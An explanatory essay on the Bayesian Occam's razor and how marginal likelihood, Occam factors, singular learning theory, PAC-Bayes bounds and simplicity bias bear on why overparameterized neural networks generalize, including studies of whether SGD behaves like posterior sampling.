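# The Bayesian Occam's razor and why overparameterized networks generalize

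## How Bayes' rule penalizes flexible models

The Bayesian Occam's razor is the claim that probability theory already penalizes models flexible enough to fit almost any data, without any added preference for simplicity. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of confidence in a statement and uses Bayes' theorem to revise that confidence as data come in. Machine-learning researchers have used the Bayesian Occam's razor to explain why neural networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples still predict new data well. People also make related claims about simplicity when arguing about what goals trained AI systems will have.

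When fitting a curve, adding terms never makes the best fit worse, so someone who goes by fit alone will always end up with the most elaborate curve available. The razor is meant to solve this problem. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, illustrate it with seven measurements from a 1608 experiment in which Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from different heights and recorded how far it then flew. A quadratic curve passes close to all seven points, while a sixth-degree polynomial passes exactly through them but gives implausible predictions for greater heights.

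Some vocabulary is needed to say what goes wrong. A *model* here means a family of possible explanations with adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, together with a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the values those parameters might take before anyone has seen the data. The quadratic law is such a family, with three coefficients as its parameters. Two models with the same formula but different priors count as different models. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under one particular setting of the parameters. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution over parameter values once the data are in:

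p(w | D, M) = p(D | w, M) × p(w | M) / p(D | M)

where w stands for the parameters, D for the data and M for the model.

A neural network is a family of the same kind, usually with very many parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a fixed function of the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the known answers on a set of examples. The remaining mismatch on those examples is the *training error*. The mismatch on fresh examples from the same source is the *test error*, and a network with low test error *generalizes* well. The sixth-degree polynomial has zero training error and, very probably, a large test error.

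### Where the penalty comes from

The denominator in Bayes' rule does not affect which parameter values come out best within one model, so people who only want to fit a curve usually ignore it. It matters a great deal for comparing models. Its name is the *marginal likelihood* (many authors call it the evidence), and it is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

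The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the models' odds before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives their odds after seeing it.

Bayes' rule penalizes flexible models because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets of a given size must sum to one. A model that spreads probability over a wide range of data sets therefore has less for each. If a narrower model also allows for data like those observed, it will usually have assigned them a higher probability.

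In an example from Jefferys and Berger, a friend known for pranks tosses a coin and gets five heads in a row. This result has probability 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/32 if it is fair, because a fair coin makes all 32 possible sequences equally likely. Both hypotheses are consistent with the result, but the Bayes factor is 32 in favour of the two-headed coin. A single tail would have ruled out the two-headed coin, because that hypothesis allows only one sequence.

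Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, worked through a case small enough to compute in full. Each data set labels the nine points of a three-by-three grid plus or minus, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible data sets. Three of their models, with one, two and three weights, separate the pluses from the minuses with a straight line whose sharpness can vary. A fourth has no parameters and gives every labelling probability 1/512. When one outer column of the grid differs from the other two, some carefully chosen settings of the three-weight model fit better than any setting of the two-weight model. The two-weight model still has the higher marginal likelihood, because such labellings are more typical of it. The parameter-free model has the highest marginal likelihood only when no sharp straight line describes the labels well.

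That last model has no parameters, yet it spreads its probability as widely as possible, which is a problem for equating complexity with the number of parameters. Murray and Ghahramani conclude that parameter counting "has no real meaning", and what matters is how thinly a model spreads its probability over data sets. This is consistent with Rasmussen and Ghahramani's observation in *Occam's Razor* (2000) that very large models sometimes perform well.

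### Two different razors

This arithmetic does not assume that simple laws are more likely to be true. That assumption is a separate, older form of Occam's razor. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (the Cambridge geophysicist, not Jefferys the astronomer) proposed that scientists should explicitly give laws with fewer parameters a higher prior probability, before any measurement.

The other razor also comes from Jeffreys's work. The significance tests in his *Theory of Probability* (1939) favour a law with many adjustable parameters only if it predicts considerably better than its simpler rival, whatever prior probabilities the two laws start with. According to Jefferys and Berger, Jeffreys never explicitly called this a form of Ockham's razor. They credit that observation to E. T. Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, to Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980, who coined the phrase "automatic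 Ockham's razor". Fowlie's *It's all in your head* (2026) quotes the condition that Smith and Spiegelhalter attached, which is that the Bayes factor favours the simpler of two models wherever nothing is lost by choosing it.

David MacKay, a physicist who brought the idea to neural networks in the early 1990s, showed how large the automatic penalty can be in his textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003). The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4", but it also fits a rule that replaces each number x by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. MacKay compares the general families behind the two rules. In the first, the starting number and the added number can each be any integer from −50 to 50, so the observed sequence has probability 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. In the second, the starting number and three fractions must all take the right values, and with comparable ranges for the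 numerators and denominators the probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The Bayes factor is therefore about forty million to one in favor of the arithmetic progression, and these are also the posterior odds if the two families have equal prior odds.

In an exchange that the statistician Andrew Gelman published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay called people who bias their models towards simplicity for some arbitrary reason "deluded and dangerous". In his view, honest Bayesian modelling already includes Occam's razor, whether or not the modeller wants it.

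### The orbit of Mercury

Jefferys and Berger's main example is a scientific dispute about Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with every orbit. Nineteenth-century astronomers could explain most of the shift by the pull of the other planets, but not the remaining shift of roughly 43 seconds of arc per century. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree.) Proposed explanations included an undiscovered planet, a ring of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun and a small change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation. Each had a quantity that astronomers could adjust to match the observed shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such adjustable quantity. Its prediction, as the figure stood in the 1920s, was 42.9 seconds of arc per century.

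Jefferys and Berger take the observed value, 41.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0, from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. If Einstein is right, observations should follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centered on 42.9 with that standard deviation. The probability density at 41.6, which is the height of the curve at that point, is about 0.16.

The adjustable Newtonian theory needs a prior before it yields a numerical prediction. Jefferys and Berger centre the prior on zero because large departures from such a well-established theory are less credible than small ones. They set its standard deviation at 50 seconds of arc because an effect big enough to shift Mercury's orbit by 100 would also have visibly disturbed Venus, the earth and Mars. With measurement error added, the theory's predictions for the observed shift follow a normal curve with mean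 0 and standard deviation 50.04. Its density at the observed value, 41.6, is about 0.0056. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two theories' densities, 28.6 in Einstein's favour. Both theories are compatible with the observation, but the Bayes factor favours Einstein's because most of the adjustable theory's probability was spread over shifts that were not observed.

The figure of 50 is an obvious place to object, so Jefferys and Berger let it vary. A wider prior spreads the Newtonian predictions thinner: at a standard deviation of 500 the Bayes factor is about 200. A much narrower one leaves 41.6 far out in the tail, which is worse still for Newton. The best choice lies in between, near 42, and even there the Bayes factor does not fall below 27.76. They then drop the assumption of a normal curve as well. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it, the Bayes factor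 is at least

√(2/π) × ( |D_F| + √(2 ln(|D_F| + 1.2)) ) × exp(−D_E² / 2)

where D_E and D_F are the distances of the observation from Einstein's prediction and from zero, in standard deviations of the measurement. With D_E = −0.65 and D_F = 20.8 this comes to about 15.

The conclusion is fairly robust, though some of the input is a matter of judgement. Jefferys and Berger say that the razor is not fully automatic, since someone has to specify what the more complex law predicts. Kass and Raftery (1995) also discuss in their review how sensitive Bayes factors are to priors on the parameters.

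Fowlie uses four measurements of a falling object to show how much the penalty depends on the prior. The example compares a quadratic law with one that adds a cubic term. With a wide prior on the cubic coefficient (a standard deviation of 50 metres per second cubed), the Bayes factor is about 120 in favour of the quadratic law. A prior that wide might suit a sheet of paper fluttering to the ground. If the cubic term instead represents a possible slow change in the strength of gravity, we know from background knowledge that the coefficient must be tiny. The prior is then narrow, the two laws predict nearly the same thing, and the Bayes factor is close to one, so the extra parameter brings almost no penalty.

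### The Occam factor

The penalty can be written as a separate number. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), does this for a model with a single parameter w, using a decomposition from the physicist Stephen Gull. Suppose that the data pin w down fairly well, so that the posterior has one peak, at a value w*. The quantity inside the integral for the marginal likelihood, p(D | w, M) p(w | M), is proportional to the posterior and has its peak in the same place. The integral is the area under that peak, which is roughly its height times its width:

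p(D | M) ≈ p(D | w*, M) × p(w* | M) × (posterior width)

If the prior is uniform over some range, its density anywhere in that range is one divided by the width of the range. Therefore

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | w*, M) × (posterior width / prior width)

A model's marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood of its best fit multiplied by the *Occam factor*, the share of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. If a parameter could have been anywhere in a range of width 100 and the data narrow it to a range of width 1, the Occam factor is 0.01. Adding that parameter raises the marginal likelihood only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable under the best fit.

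The Mercury result splits in the same way. The adjustable theory, when set to exactly 41.6, gives the observation a density of 0.20, slightly higher than Einstein's 0.16. Multiplying that density by the theory's Occam factor of about 0.028 gives the 0.0056 from before.

For k parameters with a posterior that is approximately normal in shape, MacKay gives

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | w*, M) × p(w* | M) (2π)^(k/2) (det A)^(−1/2)

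The terms after the best fit make up the Occam factor. The matrix A contains the second derivatives of −log p(w | D, M) at the peak, so it measures how sharply the posterior curves in each direction. A narrow peak gives a large determinant and a small Occam factor. When the parameters are independent, their factors multiply, so ten parameters with a factor of 0.01 each give a total of 10⁻²⁰. A parameter that is as uncertain after seeing the data as it was before has a factor of about one. This will matter for *overparameterized networks*, which have more weights than training examples.

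The approximation assumes one dominant peak, but swapping two units in a neural network along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so every peak has identical copies elsewhere. MacKay corrects for this by multiplying the result by the number of copies. The priors must also add up to one, because as the prior width grows without limit, the Occam factor shrinks towards zero and comparisons between models become meaningless.

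### The Sure Thing hypothesis

Suppose someone looks at the data and then proposes that exactly these data were bound to occur. Jaynes called this the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. It has no free parameters, so its Occam factor is 1 and the automatic razor does not penalize it. Because it gives the data probability 1, no serious model can have a higher marginal likelihood.

MacKay answers that Sure Thing belongs to an enormous class of similar hypotheses, one for every data set that might have occurred. Nobody had a reason beforehand to single out this one, so each should get a tiny prior probability. Murray and Ghahramani's grid has 512 such hypotheses. If they share their prior probability equally, the class as a whole gives every labelling probability 1/512, just as the model with no parameters does. It therefore gives orderly data a lower probability than any sensible model would.

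This is a good answer, but it concedes that the marginal likelihood guards only against flexibility that a model had before the data arrived. If someone builds a model afterwards to fit the data, the prior over models has to penalize it. MacKay mentions a practical way of setting such priors, by the length of the computer program needed to decode the data under each model, and calls it "a second sort of Occam's razor". MacKay leaves it out of the paper, arguing that with enough data the automatic razor always matters more.

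### A hundred small networks

MacKay wanted to use the razor to choose settings for neural networks. Anyone who trains a network has to choose the number of units and usually a rate of *weight decay*, a term added to the training error that penalizes large weights. In Bayesian terms, the standard form of weight decay is a normal prior on the weights, centred on zero, and a higher rate means a narrower prior. Each rate therefore defines a different model, and the marginal likelihood can rank these models.

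*Bayesian Interpolation* does the same for a curve made of 60 fixed bumps. With strong decay, the curve is too flat to follow the data. With very weak decay, it fits the data best but oscillates wildly because it also fits the noise. The marginal likelihood peaks in between. Gelman dislikes most talk of Occam factors but was happy to call this sort of thing Occam's razor. Gelman objected to analyses that report, say, a 60% probability that some coefficient is exactly zero, and would instead keep the coefficient and shrink it.

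MacKay tested this on neural networks in a 1991 conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. He trained a hundred small networks of varying complexity on a single interpolation problem and measured their error on a separate test set. The networks with the lowest training error did not generalize best. MacKay then computed each network's marginal likelihood, which requires only the training data, and reported an "extremely good" correlation between it and test error.

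The correlation depended on the prior, however. It became much poorer when MacKay forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, a scheme he describes as inconsistent. In a companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) counts the detection of poor assumptions among the benefits of the Bayesian approach, and promises a good correlation only for models "well matched to a problem". Treating a poor correlation as a sign of poor assumptions is sensible, but it makes the result weaker support for a general law, because a failed correlation can always be attributed to a bad match. The conference paper also covers only one problem and shows the relationship as a scatter plot, with no coefficient.

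The marginal likelihood measures how probable a model is within a chosen set of alternatives, whereas someone training a network wants to know how well it will perform on new data. MacKay called the correlation between the two "surprisingly good", but nobody had yet established a theoretical connection.

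## Why a network with more parameters than data can escape the penalty

At face value, the razor should count heavily against large neural networks, because they can fit almost anything. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this flexibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network had about 1.65 million weights, many times the number of training images. Without weight decay or the other usual precautions against overfitting, it fitted every training image and still classified about 86% of the test images correctly. When the researchers trained the same network with the same settings on randomly labelled images, it again reached zero training error, but its test accuracy fell to just under 10%, about the same as guessing.

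Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error for learners that cannot fit arbitrary labels. A network with a million weights might meet this condition if training only ever reached a small, simple subset of the functions it can express. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that such a network would have failed to fit the random labels. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain the result either, since restoring them raised the test accuracy only to 89%.

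The marginal likelihood could help explain why overparameterized networks generalize, because it depends on the labels as well as on the network. A network that can fit every possible labelling may still give some labellings far more probability than others.

### Weights that cost nothing

MacKay's Gaussian approximation puts a price on each weight. Suppose the prior on the weights is normal and centred on zero, with precision α (one divided by the variance). At the best fit w*, let λ be the curvature of the negative log likelihood in some direction, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move that way. The posterior precision in that direction is λ + α, so the posterior is narrower than the prior by a factor of √(α/(λ+α)). Over all directions, the Occam factor comes to

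exp(−α|w*|²/2) × ∏ √(α/(λᵢ + α))

The exponential penalizes weights far from zero. The product is the share of the prior's volume that remains plausible given the data. A direction with λ = 0 contributes a factor of one to the product.

MacKay also uses these curvatures to define an *effective number of parameters*, an idea he takes from Gull:

γ = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the data, rather than the prior, determine that direction.

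Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and α = 1, with λ = 99 in three directions and λ = 0 in the other 997. Each of the three directions multiplies the volume part of the Occam factor by √(1/100) = 0.1, and each of the others multiplies it by 1, so the volume part is 0.001. The effective number of parameters is 3 × 0.99 = 2.97. Adding another million directions with λ = 0 would change neither number.

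Overparameterized networks must have many such directions. If a network with a single numerical output fits n measurements exactly, the squared error has positive curvature in at most n directions, however many weights there are. Unlike in the example, adding units to a real network usually changes the curvature in the old directions too, so a bigger network can have a larger or a smaller penalty.

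Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied this reasoning to the random-label experiments. They used logistic regression, which is in effect a network with a single unit and was small enough for them to compute the curvatures. They trained its 785 parameters on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. With weak weight decay the model memorized random labels perfectly, and with true labels it generalized well.

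Smith and Le then compared the classifier's marginal likelihood with that of a coin-flipping model, which gives each label probability one half. On random labels, the coin-flipping model had the higher marginal likelihood at every strength of weight decay. On true labels, the classifier's was higher over a range of strengths, and it peaked at the strength that also gave the lowest test cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With very weak decay, the coin-flipping model's was higher on the true labels too, even though the classifier labelled new digits accurately. The marginal likelihood penalized the classifier's overconfidence, so it tracked the quality of the predicted probabilities more closely than it tracked accuracy.

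For deep networks, Smith and Le could not compute the curvature in millions of directions, so they relied on another group's finding that the largest curvature was higher after training on random labels. This finding fits the account but is a much weaker check than the one on the small model.

### When whole surfaces of weights fit equally well

In a neural network, the weights that fit well often form curves or surfaces, but the Gaussian approximation treats them as a cluster around a single best point. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output abx for an input x. If the correct output is always zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the best settings form two crossing lines. Where the lines cross, the curvature is zero in every direction and the formula gives no penalty, even though moving diagonally away from that point makes the fit worse.

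In a well-behaved model with k parameters, the curvature in each direction grows in proportion to the number of examples n, so each direction contributes a factor to the marginal likelihood that shrinks like 1/√n. On a log scale, this gives the standard large-sample penalty of (k/2) log n, the basis of the Bayesian information criterion. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, note that deep networks tend to violate the criterion's assumptions. The posterior then does not settle into a normal shape, and the criterion approximates the marginal likelihood poorly.

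The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out a replacement, known as singular learning theory:

−log p(D | M) ≈ −log p(D | w₀, M) + λ log n

where w₀ is a best setting of the weights. Here λ stands for the *learning coefficient*, a different quantity from the curvature above. Its definition uses volume. Take all the weights whose expected misfit is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, the share of the prior that they occupy shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in k dimensions this share shrinks like ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2 and the old penalty comes back. For the two crossing lines it shrinks more slowly, roughly like ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2 although k/2 is 1. With 1,000 examples, that is a penalty factor of about 1/32 instead of 1/1,000, leaving aside slower-changing terms. In large networks λ can be far below half the number of weights.

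Watanabe's result describes what happens when the data grow and the model stays the same size. Overparameterized networks are in the opposite situation, and Hu and Hodgkinson say that criteria based on this limit fail there as well. They work instead with a criterion for models that fit the data exactly. For linear regression that picks the exact fit with the smallest weights, it is, up to constants,

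2 log |w*| + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n

where X is the table of inputs. The number of weights has no term of its own and matters only through its effect on X and on the size of the solution. Their formulas cover linear models, so they illustrate the point for deep networks without proving it.

### From weights to functions

Many weight settings produce the same function, and predictions depend only on the function, so we can avoid much of this geometry by considering functions instead of weights. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

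Suppose that only an exact fit to a training set S will do. The likelihood of a function is then 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise, and the marginal likelihood becomes

P(S) = Σ P(f), summed over all functions f that fit S

P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the training set. After training, a function f that fits it has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the function's prior probability, so the functions that fit keep the relative odds they had in the prior.

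P(S) also provides the link to test error that MacKay lacked. A function that errs on a fraction ε of cases gets m random examples all right with probability (1−ε)^m, so functions with error above ε contribute at most (1−ε)^m to P(S) on average. If P(S) is much larger than that, most of it must come from functions with error at most ε.

PAC-Bayes bounds turn this reasoning into a guarantee. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove one for two-class problems in which some function in the model labels everything correctly:

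−ln(1−ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)] / (m−1)

The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ over the choice of training set and, given that set, at least 1−η over the choice of a function from the posterior.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and P(S) is 10⁻²⁰. Since ln(10²⁰) is about 46, the main term is 46/999, or 0.046, which alone would limit the error to about 4.5%. With δ and η both at 0.05, the remaining terms raise the limit to about 5.7%. A model that gave all labellings equal probability would have a much smaller P(S) of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. For that model, the main term allows an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

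The bound holds even if the prior is not true, but P(S) is large only if the network's prior suits the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis compared the bound with the measured error of 19 network designs on five image collections. The bound followed changes in error reasonably well as they varied the data, the design and the number of examples, but it could not capture the effect of a network's width or of the training method. Applying the bound to ordinary training also assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, finds functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would.

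### Functions of seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that a random network is biased towards functions with short descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. Nobody can compute K in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as the length of a compressed file.

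In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for the output at each input, and compressing the string gives an estimate of the function's complexity, K. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded the function each one produced. When the weights had a spread (σ_w) of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ.

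That rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The two trends cancel, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the preference for simple functions were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

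Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by raising σ_w to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they now held most of the probability. The researchers trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. Some 2⁶⁴ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test cases. The σ_w = 1 network made far fewer test errors than the σ_w = 8 network on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

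Another experiment, with 100 training cases, limited the complexity of the functions the learners could use. As the limit rose past the complexity of the target, the random learner's error rose steadily, while the error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed because its prior already made complex functions very unlikely.

The value of σ_w sets both the prior and the starting point of training, so a network with σ_w = 8 might do worse in this comparison only because it trains worse. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this concern by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. This calculation leaves out training, yet it predicted fairly well which levels of complexity the trained networks would reach.

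The team could not run the same check on images because the networks were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods, so the support from images is only qualitative. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with larger σ_w again generalized worse, and on MNIST, random networks with larger σ_w produced more complex functions by a different measure.

A network that prefers simple functions can still learn complicated ones, because the penalty for complexity stays fixed while evidence accumulates. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) express this as the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to describe the labels given that rule. If a more complex rule takes 20 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 200 examples. In their experiments,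 networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, and the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The networks switched between features in the order that the calculation predicted.

### Which razor is this?

The "inbuilt Occam's razor" of the title is a preference among functions within one model. In that respect it resembles Wrinch and Jeffreys's proposal to give simpler laws a higher prior probability, but it arises from how weights map to functions rather than by design.

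The automatic razor compares whole models, which for networks means comparing their values of P(S). The σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 networks have the same number of weights and differ only in their priors. If the labels came from a simple rule, P(S) will usually be higher for σ_w = 1, because more of its prior lies on simple functions. If they came from a rule that the σ_w = 8 network produces more often, P(S) would be higher for that network. P(S) depends on how well the prior matches the data, so a prior that favors simple functions raises it only when the data are simple.

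Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, build a general account of generalization on this distinction. In their terms, a model's *support* is the range of data sets to which it gives any probability, and its *inductive bias* is how it divides the probability among them. In their view, a good model has wide support, because the truth is usually complicated, and an inductive bias towards the kind of data one expects. Like Murray and Ghahramani, they do not think the number of parameters matters in itself.

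Researchers reproduced the random-label puzzle with Gaussian processes, which shows that it is not peculiar to neural networks. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, and networks with random weights come to resemble one as they get very wide. The Gaussian process fitted images with random labels perfectly, but it also generalized when trained on the real labels. Its marginal likelihood fell as the researchers corrupted more of the labels.

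Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same case with polynomials, penalizing the coefficients of higher powers of x more heavily. A 150th-order polynomial with this penalty follows simple data smoothly and can still fit pure noise. Wilson also compared a quadratic, a plain 15th-order polynomial and a penalized 15th-order one on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalized polynomial always did at least as well as the others. Textbooks often show the marginal likelihood choosing a polynomial of intermediate order, which Wilson attributes to a bad prior that treats all the coefficients alike.

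For a formal guarantee, Wilson turns to a bound that uses Kolmogorov complexity directly. With probability at least 1−δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where test error means the expected error on new data. The size of a compressed file can stand in for K, because it gives an upper limit. If a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bits, its error is below roughly 8%. At a million bits the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. The number of weights matters only so far as it makes the compressed file longer.

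Sterkenburg and colleagues think this kind of explanation leaves a gap. The classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, but Wilson and Mingard's team appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and they add that which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. Wilson's bound does apply to individual functions, but it starts from a version that works for any prior fixed in advance, so a prior that favoured some bizarre family of functions would give an equally valid guarantee whenever one of those functions happened to fit the data. The objection seems right to me as far as the mathematics goes. The bounds explain why a network generalizes once a simple function fits the data, but explaining why a simple function so often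 fits requires a further assumption about real data.

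## Whether this explains how trained networks generalize

The Bayesian account assumes that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling of well-fitting weights would, that models with a higher marginal likelihood predict new data better, and that simple functions are right more often than complicated ones. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions.

### Does SGD sample like a Bayesian?

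SGD computes each step from a small batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. Smith and Le point out that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, SGD with the right amount of noise would sample weights from the Bayesian posterior. It would then end up in each valley of the error surface with a probability proportional to that valley's contribution to the marginal likelihood. Real gradient noise is much less uniform, so only experiments can show how closely SGD resembles posterior sampling.

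In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis trained standard networks many times, each time until the network made no training errors. They estimated how often training produced each function and found that this correlated closely with the function's posterior probability. A tiny fraction of functions had very high posterior probability, and SGD mostly found those same functions. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for functions that generalize.

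Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this comparison relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. They instead sampled finite networks by "guess and check", which draws random weights and keeps only the networks that get every training label right. Chiang and colleagues had used the same method to argue for the *volume hypothesis*, the claim that most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data is taken up by those that generalize well. The number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of examples, so Peleg and Hein used only two classes at a time and at most 32 digits from MNIST or 24 photographs from CIFAR-10.

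SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits and random sampling 82.8% when the training set was 16 images of zeros and sevens and the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work. Peleg and Hein attributed the similar results to the starting weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny once the network labels the training images correctly, and SGD nearly stops. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling didn't improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels these networks predict. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them.

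This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for very small training sets, since SGD reliably reaches weights that random sampling rarely finds. But guessing would score 50% on this task, so the prior accounts for much of the accuracy even with so few examples.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved generalization under SGD but made little difference under random sampling, and the probability that random weights fit the training set, P(S), stayed about the same. This supports the idea that extra weights need not incur an Occam penalty, but it also means the prior does not explain why wider networks do better under SGD. Adding layers lowered P(S) and worsened generalization under random sampling, while generalization under SGD either worsened or stayed about the same.

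Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion using a method from molecular physics. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as energy, then estimated how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. They confined the weights to a fixed range to keep the volume finite. On 250 MNIST images, typical weights with a low training loss had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for weights trained with SGD. On the other tasks, which had between 40 and 2,500 training examples, typical weights also did at least about as well as trained ones.

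The digit network had only 362 weights, however, and SGD may do badly in networks that small. In a separate task, the advantage of typical weights shrank as the networks grew wider and disappeared in a network with about a million weights.

### Counting the networks that fit

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the two studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. To test training sets too large for guess and check, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. This makes the number of possible networks finite, so one can ask how many of the networks that fit the training set have each level of test accuracy.

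Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, far too many to list. The team estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists use to find a system's *density of states*, the number of arrangements it has at each energy. The team used training and test accuracy in place of energy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and updates an estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is. It always accepts a step to a rarer combination, but only sometimes accepts a step to a more common one. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes another visit less likely. Once the visits are spread evenly, the ratios between the estimates are roughly right, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

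The counts have a sharp peak, so a randomly chosen network that fits the training data almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the average test accuracy from gradient descent on the whole training set. The tasks are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, both with ten classes.

| Test accuracy (%), random sampling / gradient descent | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
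|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base network | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base network | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

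For the base network on MNIST, the gap fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. With SGD on small batches, it fell from 27 to about 7. Every gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30, although four of the twelve grew again between 300 and 600, mostly by about a point.

Part of the narrowing comes from both methods getting closer to 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is unclear whether random sampling would catch up with more data. The amount of data cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement, because Yang and colleagues found their advantage even in a task with 40 examples.

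At 600 examples, the prior alone raises the base network's accuracy on MNIST from the 10% expected from guessing to 75%, and training adds another 13.5 points. That fits a weaker version of the claim, in which the prior explains most of the generalization and training explains some. But these networks are tiny by current standards, and two-valued weights are unusual.

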